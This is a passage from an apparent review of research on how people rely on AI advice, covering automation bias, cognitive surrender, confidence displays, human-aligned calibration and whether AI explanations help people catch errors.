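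In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every problem whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's faulty answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92% versus 88%), so they were better at telling correct answers from faulty ones.

| Accuracy | No chatbot | Correct advice available | Faulty advice available |
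|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave conclude that payment and feedback reduced people's dependence on the chatbot. But the table shows that accuracy improved more without advice than with faulty advice. Faulty advice put people 12 points below their unaided level in the control group and 19 points below it in the paid group. People may have rejected faulty advice more often partly because they worked harder on the problems and found the right answer themselves. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

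People who trusted AI more deferred to it more. In the first experiment, the odds of following faulty advice were about three and a half times as high for a participant one standard deviation above average in trust as for one with average trust. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, lost less accuracy to faulty advice.

### Surrender and offloading

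Shaw and Nave call the uncritical acceptance of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands a defined task to a tool but keeps reasoning about the problem. Working out which sum to do and then using a calculator is offloading, while surrender is pasting the whole problem into an AI and copying out the answer without questioning it.

The distinction between surrender and offloading depends on what someone is thinking, but the experiments recorded only answers. Shaw and Nave therefore looked at problems where a person had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted giving the chatbot's answer as surrender (73% of these cases) and rejecting it for the correct answer as offloading (20%). In the rest, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one. Payment and feedback reduced surrender to 58%.

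This measure can misclassify people in both directions. Someone who thinks hard about the bat-and-ball problem, wrongly arrives at 10 cents and then sees the chatbot give the same answer would count as having surrendered. On problems where the chatbot is right, the measure would miss someone who copies every answer without reading it.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In those experiments people could only be right or wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) also measured how often people declined to answer. Its five experiments had 3,132 participants and used six questions about visual details in films, such as which vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose questions that the language model in the study, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

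In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the other three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
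|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| The same, with money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, second version | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| The same, with money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| The same, with money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The AI group answered more questions and got fewer right, so some people must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed. Having money at stake made people ask the AI less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the second version) and improved their accuracy. But even then, they declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of stakes on how often people declined, but none of the three experiments supported this.

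In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100, compared with 37.7 for people without AI. When a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, answering pays on average if the chance of being right is above 50%, so anyone that confident should answer. Their mistake was believing the AI, because only 17% of their answers were right. They lost about 6.4 cents per question, while people without AI lost about 1.3 cents. The researchers suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond, but misplaced confidence could explain the results more simply, and the threshold may not have moved.

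That belief would have served them better with a newer chatbot. In July 2026 the researchers put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the vehicle question but were often right on the others. No one has yet tested whether people give up saying "I don't know" as much when the AI is usually right.

### Doctors with erroneous advice

Doctors can check advice against their training and the patient's notes, whereas people answering film trivia have little to check it against. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors in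 both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors whose AI recommendations contained errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the other doctors, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole difference came from the three cases with altered recommendations, it would be about 28 points on each of them. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not whether doctors with partly wrong advice do worse than doctors with no advice.

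All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. This matters for regulation because Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to remain aware of automation bias. Following amendments in July 2026, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and from August 2028 to systems under Annex I (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

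A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave 72 doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations contained errors in three of six cases for both groups, but one group also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and a rating of each recommendation by other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, so doctors can avoid some of these errors when they are shown which recommendations to check.

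Experience partly protects people from accepting wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

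Physicians who check an AI's sources can still change a right answer to a wrong one. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease and then see an AI's answer with its sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

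In 48 cases, a physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did, so they weren't simply obeying the AI. The sources may have influenced their decisions, but physicians who already found the wrong answer convincing may also have read its sources more generously.

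### When following wrong advice is sensible

In nearly all of these experiments, the adviser was wrong far more often than people had reason to expect. Deferring to a usually reliable adviser can be the best policy, as it may have been for the radiologist whose tool was right about enlarged hearts 95 times in 100. An experiment with so many errors could make deferring look like a bad habit even if it usually serves people well.

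Suppose an office worker asks a chatbot 100 questions. Each wrong answer costs her firm $10. Checking an answer costs $1 of her time and always reveals the correct answer. Without the chatbot or any checking, she would be right 60% of the time. The table gives the total cost of three policies, first with the chatbot she is used to and then with one a researcher has altered.

| Policy | Chatbot right 95% of the time | Chatbot right 50% of the time |
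|---|---|---|
| Follow every answer | $50 | $500 |
| Check every answer | $100 | $100 |
| Rely on her own first guess | $400 | $400 |

With her usual chatbot, following every answer is the cheapest policy, even though five of the answers are wrong. With the altered chatbot, the same habit is the most expensive of the three. Checking pays when

chance of error × cost of error > cost of checking

For the usual chatbot, the expected loss from not checking an answer is 0.05 × $10 = $0.50, which is less than the $1 that a check costs. If an error cost $100, the expected loss would be $5, so she should check everything.

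She should also change her habit once she sees that something is wrong. If she starts out 90% sure that she has the usual chatbot, and the altered one is ten times as likely to make an error, then one error raises the chance that she has the altered one from 10% to 53%, and a second raises it to 92%. Sensible deference should therefore end soon after she sees mistakes, while neglect would continue despite them.

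Records of whether people checked would separate the two most directly. Skitka's students could check a recommendation by looking at a gauge, and anyone can test the 10-cent answer by adding $0.10 and $1.10. When a check is that easy, skipping it is hard to defend as a way of saving effort. But neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues recorded whether people checked. Given the pilots' false memories, researchers would do better to log clicks or eye movements than to ask people whether they checked.

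People's confidence is weaker evidence of why they accept wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were about as confident when the chatbot's advice was wrong as when it was correct. This suggests they caught few of its errors, but someone who sensibly trusts an adviser that is right 95% of the time would also be equally sure of every answer. A better test is whether people's confidence falls after they see the adviser fail.

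If deference is a considered choice, it should also depend on how reliable people think the adviser is, but the evidence for this is mixed. Trust in AI predicted deference in Shaw and Nave's experiments. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, however, an AI wrongly classified some patients as especially sensitive to a drug, and most physicians gave those patients more doses regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was.

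Participants rejected twice as many faulty answers once they had financial incentives and feedback, so they were evidently able to catch some errors. Their earlier deference may have been a reasonable way to save effort on problems that paid nothing. But they still followed faulty advice 58% of the time with incentives and feedback, which is harder to excuse. Some of those cases came before they had seen the chatbot fail, so a better measure of unjustified deference is how often they followed it after two or three visible errors.

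In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly people respond to errors they have seen. They showed 577 people an AI's ten attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

| Errors seen | Bid that would break even | Average bid |
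|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 in 10 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 in 10 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

The break-even bids assume that the AI would succeed as often as in the demonstration, but participants had to write their own instructions for it and may have expected less. If they expected 60% of the demonstrated success rate, a bid of 27 cents would be right after one error, but after five errors they should have bid 15 cents instead of 21. People relied less on the AI when it made more errors, but they didn't reduce their reliance enough, although some caution is reasonable after only ten examples.

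Anthis and colleagues had also expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complex ones, because a tool that fails at easy tasks seems less predictable. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, too close to establish a difference. People would need to know which diagrams the AI got wrong to decide which of its answers to check, but average bids can't show whether they learned this.

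## What stated confidence does

Designers show a confidence figure next to an AI's answer to help people decide whether to follow it. A person can compare the figure with her own chance of being right.

Suppose an X-ray tool reads 20 images, ten with 90% confidence and ten with 55%, and its confidence is well calibrated. On average, it gets 9 of the first ten right and 5.5 of the second, or 14.5 in total. A radiologist who is right 70% of the time on both kinds of image would average 14 alone. If she follows the tool when its confidence is 90% and relies on her own reading when it is 55%, she averages 9 + 7 = 16. If she has neither the confidence figures nor another way to tell the two kinds apart, the best she can average is 14.5, by following the tool every time.

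The gain disappears if the images that are hard for the tool are also hard for her. She might be right on 85% of the first ten and 55% of the second ten. Her average is still 70%, but the tool is now at least as accurate as she is on both kinds, so on these figures she has no reason to overrule it.

### Better-directed trust, same accuracy

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports a similar result. In its experiment, 72 online workers predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and how many in ten people with each characteristic earned that much. After 20 practice cases with feedback, they predicted 40 more and each time chose between their own answer and a model's. Half saw the model's confidence, expressed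 as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

When the model's confidence was above 80%, workers who saw the model's confidence figures chose its answer more often than workers who didn't. Below 80%, there was little difference between the groups. Workers without the figures relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. The pattern was the same when workers had to decide whether to hand the case to the model without seeing its prediction. Yet seeing the figures didn't significantly improve the accuracy of the final answers.

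The workers were right 65% of the time alone and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every confidence level, even the lowest. When its confidence was high, the workers usually agreed with it already, so trusting it more changed few answers. The experiment had only nine workers in each of its eight conditions, so it could have missed a small gain. But no rule based on the model's confidence alone could have beaten following the model every time.

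Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage by training a second model without data on marital status, the most important of the eight facts, and telling the workers that the model lacked it. This also made no significant difference, perhaps because the second model was nearly as accurate as the first (83% against 84% in advance tests). Similarly, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to the pair's performance in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

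### Why calibration is not enough

A calibrated confidence figure is correct only on average. The radiologist also has her own opinion of each case, and the same figure may be far too high or too low among the cases where she is confident.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that this can keep a rational person from making the best decisions, even if the AI's figures are perfectly calibrated. They call a person rational if she never becomes less inclined to answer "enlarged" when her own confidence in enlargement or the tool's goes up. The table adds numbers to an example from their proof and gives the true chance that the heart is enlarged in six equally common situations.

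| Radiologist's confidence in enlargement | Tool shows 40% | Tool shows 50% | Tool shows 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | does not occur | does not occur |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | does not occur |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The tool is perfectly calibrated. When it shows 40%, for instance, the average chance of enlargement is (20 + 20 + 80)/3 = 40%. The radiologist's confidence is informative too, because the chance rises from 20% to 50% to 60% as she becomes more confident.

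The best policy is to answer "enlarged" in the three situations where the chance is 80%, which makes her right 80% of the time. But when she is highly confident, this means answering "enlarged" if the tool shows 40% and "normal" if it shows 50%. Hardly anyone would discover such a rule. The best rational policy is to answer "enlarged" whenever she is highly confident or the tool shows at least 50%. This makes her right 70% of the time, which is still better than the 60% that she and the tool each achieve alone. So poor alignment can keep a pair from its best possible result without ruling out complementarity.

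Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI's confidence human-aligned if this reversal never happens. In an aligned system, the true chance of enlargement never falls when one of the two confidences rises and the other stays the same or rises too. The maximum alignment error is the size of the worst reversal:

alignment error = chance at the lower pair of confidences − chance at the higher pair

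In the example, the alignment error is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With perfect alignment, some rational policy is provably as good as any policy that uses the two confidences. If the alignment error is at most α, the best rational policy loses at most 2.5α in accuracy, so an error of 0.02 lowers accuracy by at most five percentage points.

The proposed remedy is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. When the radiologist is highly confident, the tool in the example would show 80%, 20% and 80% instead of 40%, 50% and 80%. The tool needs her confidence as an input before it shows a figure, so this remedy requires the answer-first form. It also changes her role, because she would mainly contribute a first opinion rather than the final decision. The new figure already accounts for her confidence, so she would do best to follow it unless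 she knows something that her confidence doesn't express.

As a first check, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 existing predictions by 471 people on four tasks. They scored people and AI by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that confidence is higher for a randomly chosen positive case than for a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 50%. People with AI beat the AI alone only at recognising American cities in photographs, the task with the best alignment.

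The other tasks fit the theory less well. Alignment was worst for predicting income, yet people with AI scored 79.9% on that task, almost the same as the AI's 80.0%. Alignment was much better for dating paintings, but people with AI scored 82.0%, further below the AI's 86.7%. The tasks also differed in how skilled people were compared with the AI, so this is weak evidence about alignment.

### Testing alignment with a card game

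The same two researchers then varied alignment within one task. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), participants saw 21 of the 65 red and black cards in a pile. The game drew a card from the pile, and they guessed its colour and gave their confidence that it was red. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. They won or lost a point in each of the 24 rounds, and each point was worth 12 pence.

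The AI was perfectly calibrated in the first three groups, which had about 100 people each. The researchers varied alignment by changing which cards participants saw. In the low-alignment group, the visible cards leaned towards the AI's figure, so when the AI underestimated the share of red cards, the participant tended to underestimate it too. In the other two groups, the visible cards either were a fair sample or leaned away from the AI's figure.

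The researchers counted how often people's final guess was the more common colour in the pile. When the first guess was the less common colour, people in the two better-aligned groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often than people in the low-alignment group.

Alignment itself probably doesn't explain this gap. Changing the visible cards also changed how often the person and the AI made the same mistake. In the low-alignment group, the AI disagreed with people's first guesses less often, so it had fewer chances to correct them. The researchers also calculated that the best accuracy any rational policy could reach was nearly the same in every group, so the limit their theory describes can't account for the 15-point gap.

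A fourth group gives a cleaner test. Its cards were biased in the same way as the low-alignment group's, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's figures for each level of confidence, using data from 302 other people. This reduced the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. Final guesses improved by about two percentage points, but the evidence was strong only for rounds where the first guess was already right. Better alignment seems to help a little, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect if more data allow them to remove more of the error.

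### The person's own confidence

To use the tool's figures well, the radiologist in the opening example, who is right 70% of the time, also has to know roughly how accurate she is. If she feels 95% sure of every reading, she won't follow the tool even when it shows 90%, and she scores 14. If she feels only 50% sure, she follows it every time and scores 14.5. She gets the full 16 only if her confidence in herself is between 55% and 90%. A rough estimate is enough here, but with a tool that shows many different figures, any error in her self-confidence would lead to some wrong choices.

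People have some sense of when they are right. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared participants' confidence ratings with their accuracy at each rating and found a correlation of 0.48 within individuals. A correlation can't show whether people are too confident overall. Someone who is right 60% of the time when 80% sure, and 70% of the time when 95% sure, has confidence that rises with accuracy but is too high in both cases. In the same study, people who had an AI's help were slightly more confident than people who didn't.

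Practising with an AI may help people learn how confident to be in their own judgements, but the best way to display the AI's probabilities for practice may differ from the best way to display them for making decisions. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices first learned to state probabilities, with feedback after each judgement. They then practised with an AI that was right about 94% of the time, and finally took a test without the AI or feedback. Everyone practised with the same AI, but saw its probabilities displayed in one of three ways. The study concludes that people can learn calibration from an AI, but that the AI's best-calibrated probabilities aren't necessarily the best for teaching. This may be because an AI with 94% accuracy is rightly almost certain most of the time, and a novice who copies its confidence will be overconfident.

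### Confidence in words

Chatbots usually answer without giving a numerical confidence, so readers have to infer from the text how reliable an answer is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about reliability is lost this way. They recorded the probability that each of three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o) assigned internally to its answers. Participants saw the question and the model's answer with an explanation, but not the probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The 301 participants each judged 40 answers.

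Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers to multiple-choice questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. One measure of this ability, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was between 0.75 and 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities, but only 0.59 or 0.60 for the readers' confidence. The internal probabilities therefore contained usable information about the models' mistakes that the explanations didn't convey.

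The overestimation may be smaller in everyday use. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which left the models right on only 50% to 63% of them. Readers who were used to chatbots doing better would have expected too much. But the choice of questions can't explain why readers were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the wide range of confidence should have made this easier.

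In a second set of experiments, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. Readers' confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC on this task was 0.54 with long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) and 0.57 with answers that gave only the phrase.

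Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where it did. In those ratings, participants' judgements of the AI were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation, because no participant used a system whose wording was reliable throughout. Better judgements of the AI also wouldn't necessarily have led to better answers. When participants answered the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who know so little about a question benefit from a warning that the model is unsure only if they can look up the answer or decline to give one.

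All three models are several generations old, so the figures for how much information they had about their own mistakes may not hold for current models. More recently, in the 2026 trivia tournament, the AIs' stated confidence was of little use for settling disagreements.

Small changes in wording can have large effects on reliance. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer introduced by various phrases:

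| Phrase before the answer | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. With a sample that small, chance could easily explain the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", though it is unlikely to explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table.

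Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether hedges lead to better decisions. They gave 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions, most with answers from a fictional AI search engine. Some participants saw answers with first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…", some saw answers with general hedges such as "It's not clear, but…", and some saw answers without hedges. People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often and gave more correct answers, apparently because they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. General hedges had similar but weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of hedge could be due to chance, so the study doesn't prove that first-person hedges work better.

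The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than others. The hedges probably helped by prompting participants to check the linked sources or look elsewhere. If they had been unable to check, the same hedges would have led them to reject right answers as readily as wrong ones.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker effects of confidence displays in a larger experiment. In June 2025, 5,151 American AI users each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots showed high or low confidence, as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Their ratings of correct and incorrect answers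 differed by about the same amount, even though the incorrect drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

The experiment measured impressions rather than decisions, and each person saw only one answer. Steyvers and colleagues' participants saw confident and doubtful wording side by side over 40 questions, so they could compare the two. A single confidence label or figure may mean little to someone who doesn't know what the chatbot usually shows.

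People also disagree about what a confidence percentage means. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check again. Several switched between meanings during the interview. A user who thinks 85% means the answer has been verified would be misled even if the figure were perfectly calibrated.

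Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should err towards understating their confidence, because people lost more trust after errors stated with high confidence. But understating confidence can also lead people to reject advice that is usually right. If the tool in the opening example showed 65% on the ten images where it is right 90% of the time, the radiologist would keep her own reading on all 20 images and score 14, the same as without the tool.

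## What explanations do

Even a well-calibrated confidence figure gives a person nothing to check, so designers add explanations in the hope that people will catch wrong answers by noticing bad reasons. Suppose the X-ray tool reports an enlarged heart and highlights the part of the image that most affected its output. If the highlight is on a metal marker beside the dog, the radiologist has good reason to ignore the report. If it is on the edge of the heart, she knows where to look again.

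Some explanations highlight the words of a text, the regions of an image or the facts in a record that most affected an output. One way to find those regions in an image is to black out small patches one at a time and record how much the model's score changes. Others show similar examples, such as X-rays of dogs with confirmed diagnoses. Written rationales give reasons for the answer, and cited sources link to documents where a person can look it up. Chatbots often supply both.

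### More acceptance of right and wrong answers alike

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on three tasks. Online workers classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 law-exam questions. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as unaided workers, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the exam. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the law-exam data.

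Each condition had about 100 workers. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted phrases for the reviews and short rationales for the exam questions. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, while others also supported its second choice.

On beer reviews, workers were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted words supporting its answer. Adding an explanation didn't significantly improve accuracy over the answer and confidence alone in any of the tasks, which fits the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, where explanations had no average effect. Phrases picked by an expert didn't raise accuracy either, although more workers found them useful.

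The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and exam questions, explaining the AI's answer made workers more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong. But on book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes for themselves.

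Earlier studies had seemed more favourable because the AI in them was much more accurate than the people. Bansal and colleagues list several, including these:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Predicting income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrients in food | 46% | 75% | 74% |

When an AI is more accurate than the people it advises, anything that makes them accept its answers more often will raise their accuracy. Suppose an explanation leads someone to follow the AI in ten more disagreements on yes-or-no questions, regardless of who is right. If the AI is right in eight of them, she gains eight correct answers and loses two, but if she and the AI are equally accurate, she gains five and loses five. Her accuracy rises only in the first case, even though she judges the advice no better than in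 the second.

A convincing explanation is informative only if wrong answers come with convincing explanations less often than right ones do. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × (share of right answers with a convincing explanation / share of wrong answers with a convincing explanation)

An AI that is right 80% of the time might give convincing explanations for 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. Seeing a convincing explanation should then raise the chance that the answer is right only from 80% to 81%. If it gave them for only 30% of its wrong answers, the chance would rise to 92%.

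Highlights tend to be convincing whether the AI is right or wrong, because they show the evidence that favoured its answer. One book review in the experiment opened with praise but ended with criticism. The AI classified it as positive and highlighted the opening, so a reader who trusted the highlight could easily have stopped reading there.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Reading an explanation also takes effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh this effort against what they expect to gain from it. If checking an explanation takes about as long as doing the task, many people will do neither and accept the AI's answer. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking take much less effort than doing the task. In the earlier office worker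 example, an explanation that cut the cost of a check from $1 to 20 cents would make checking worthwhile, because an unchecked answer costs her firm 50 cents on average.

The researchers tested this account with mazes, in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of a maze's four exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

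In the first study, the mazes measured 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. In the largest mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and found the right exit more often than people who saw only the suggestion. In the small and medium mazes, the path made no clear difference to overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a benefit in the medium mazes too, and suggest that these were still too easy. That may be true, but their account would be easier to test if it specified in advance how hard a task has to be for an explanation to help.

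The other studies varied how much effort checking took and how much people were paid for accuracy. Written directions ("left, left, up…") led to more overreliance than the highlighted path, because people had to trace each step themselves. When the part of the path beyond the wall turned blue, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per correct maze also reduced overreliance.

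These results are good evidence that people use explanations when checking is easy enough. But every wrong suggestion in the mazes came with a visible error, which isn't guaranteed in real systems. The highlighted praise in the book review was genuine, so a reader who checked it would have found no error.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. For example, an AI asked where Albert Einstein was born might answer "Ulm" and highlight the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. A person can confirm the answer by reading that sentence, which is much quicker than searching the article. If the AI had answered "Munich" and highlighted the sentence about his family moving there in 1880, the person could see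 that the sentence didn't support the answer.

Suppose a person has to decide whether a film review is positive. The AI answers "positive" and highlights praise for the special effects and the theme. The reviewer did write that praise, but then complained about the characters and concluded that the film was terrible. To find out whether the highlights are representative, the person has to read the whole review, as she would have done without the AI.

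Even an inaccurate AI can help people who can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that has to identify which of 1,000 kinds of object is in an image and is right only 10% of the time. A person who is right 80% of the time alone, and can tell whenever the AI is right, accepts its correct answers and identifies the objects in the other images herself. Her accuracy is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, assuming the other images are no harder for her than usual.

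An explanation can also reveal a flaw in a tool's reasoning without showing whether its answer is correct. If a tool for detecting lung cancer highlights a spot outside the lung, a doctor knows its reasoning is faulty, but she still has to read the scan because the tool may be right for the wrong reason. For predictions such as whether a defendant will be re-arrested, no explanation can show in advance whether the answer is correct.

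Fok and Weld sorted 29 published comparisons by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, the results showed complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Three of the other 24 also showed complementarity, but in those three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld sorted the comparisons themselves, and the evidence would be stronger if someone unaware of the results had done it.

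A newer experiment suggests that they drew the line in the wrong place for at least one task. They counted the law-exam rationales in Bansal and colleagues' study as impossible to verify. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 students ten law-exam questions with answers from GPT-5, six of them right and four wrong. They compared four displays, with 20 students each:

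| Display | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and GPT-5 rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

GPT-5's rationales helped students accept right answers and correct wrong ones, and raised their accuracy above the 60% they would have scored by accepting every answer. A good argument may make a logic problem easier to check than Fok and Weld assumed. But only four of the answers were wrong, so one or two rationales with an obvious flaw could account for much of the improvement in error correction. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, so at least one is probably a copying mistake.

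The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles. In one study, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer but did not improve further when they saw the explanation (48.8%). Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw the explanation.

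### Why a rationale may not describe the model's reasoning

People often take a chatbot's explanation as an account of how it reached its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and nine interpreted its explanations at least partly this way. But a language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word. Developers also train it to produce replies that people rate highly, and people tend to like detailed explanations. Neither the way it generates text nor this training requires the explanation to match the computation behind the answer.

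While preparing a second study, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. ChatGPT produced arguments for both answers to each question.

Some models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) cite evidence that the answer can be right even when this text doesn't reflect the model's computation, or even make sense. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries of this text.

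An explanation can be useful even if it misdescribes the model's reasoning. If a chatbot sets out a calculation line by line, the reader can check each line regardless of how the model found the answer. Fok and Weld therefore argue that, for a single decision, being able to verify the answer matters more than knowing how the model reached it. Someone predicting the model's behavior in other cases would need an accurate account of its reasoning.

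### Rationales and sources in chatbot answers

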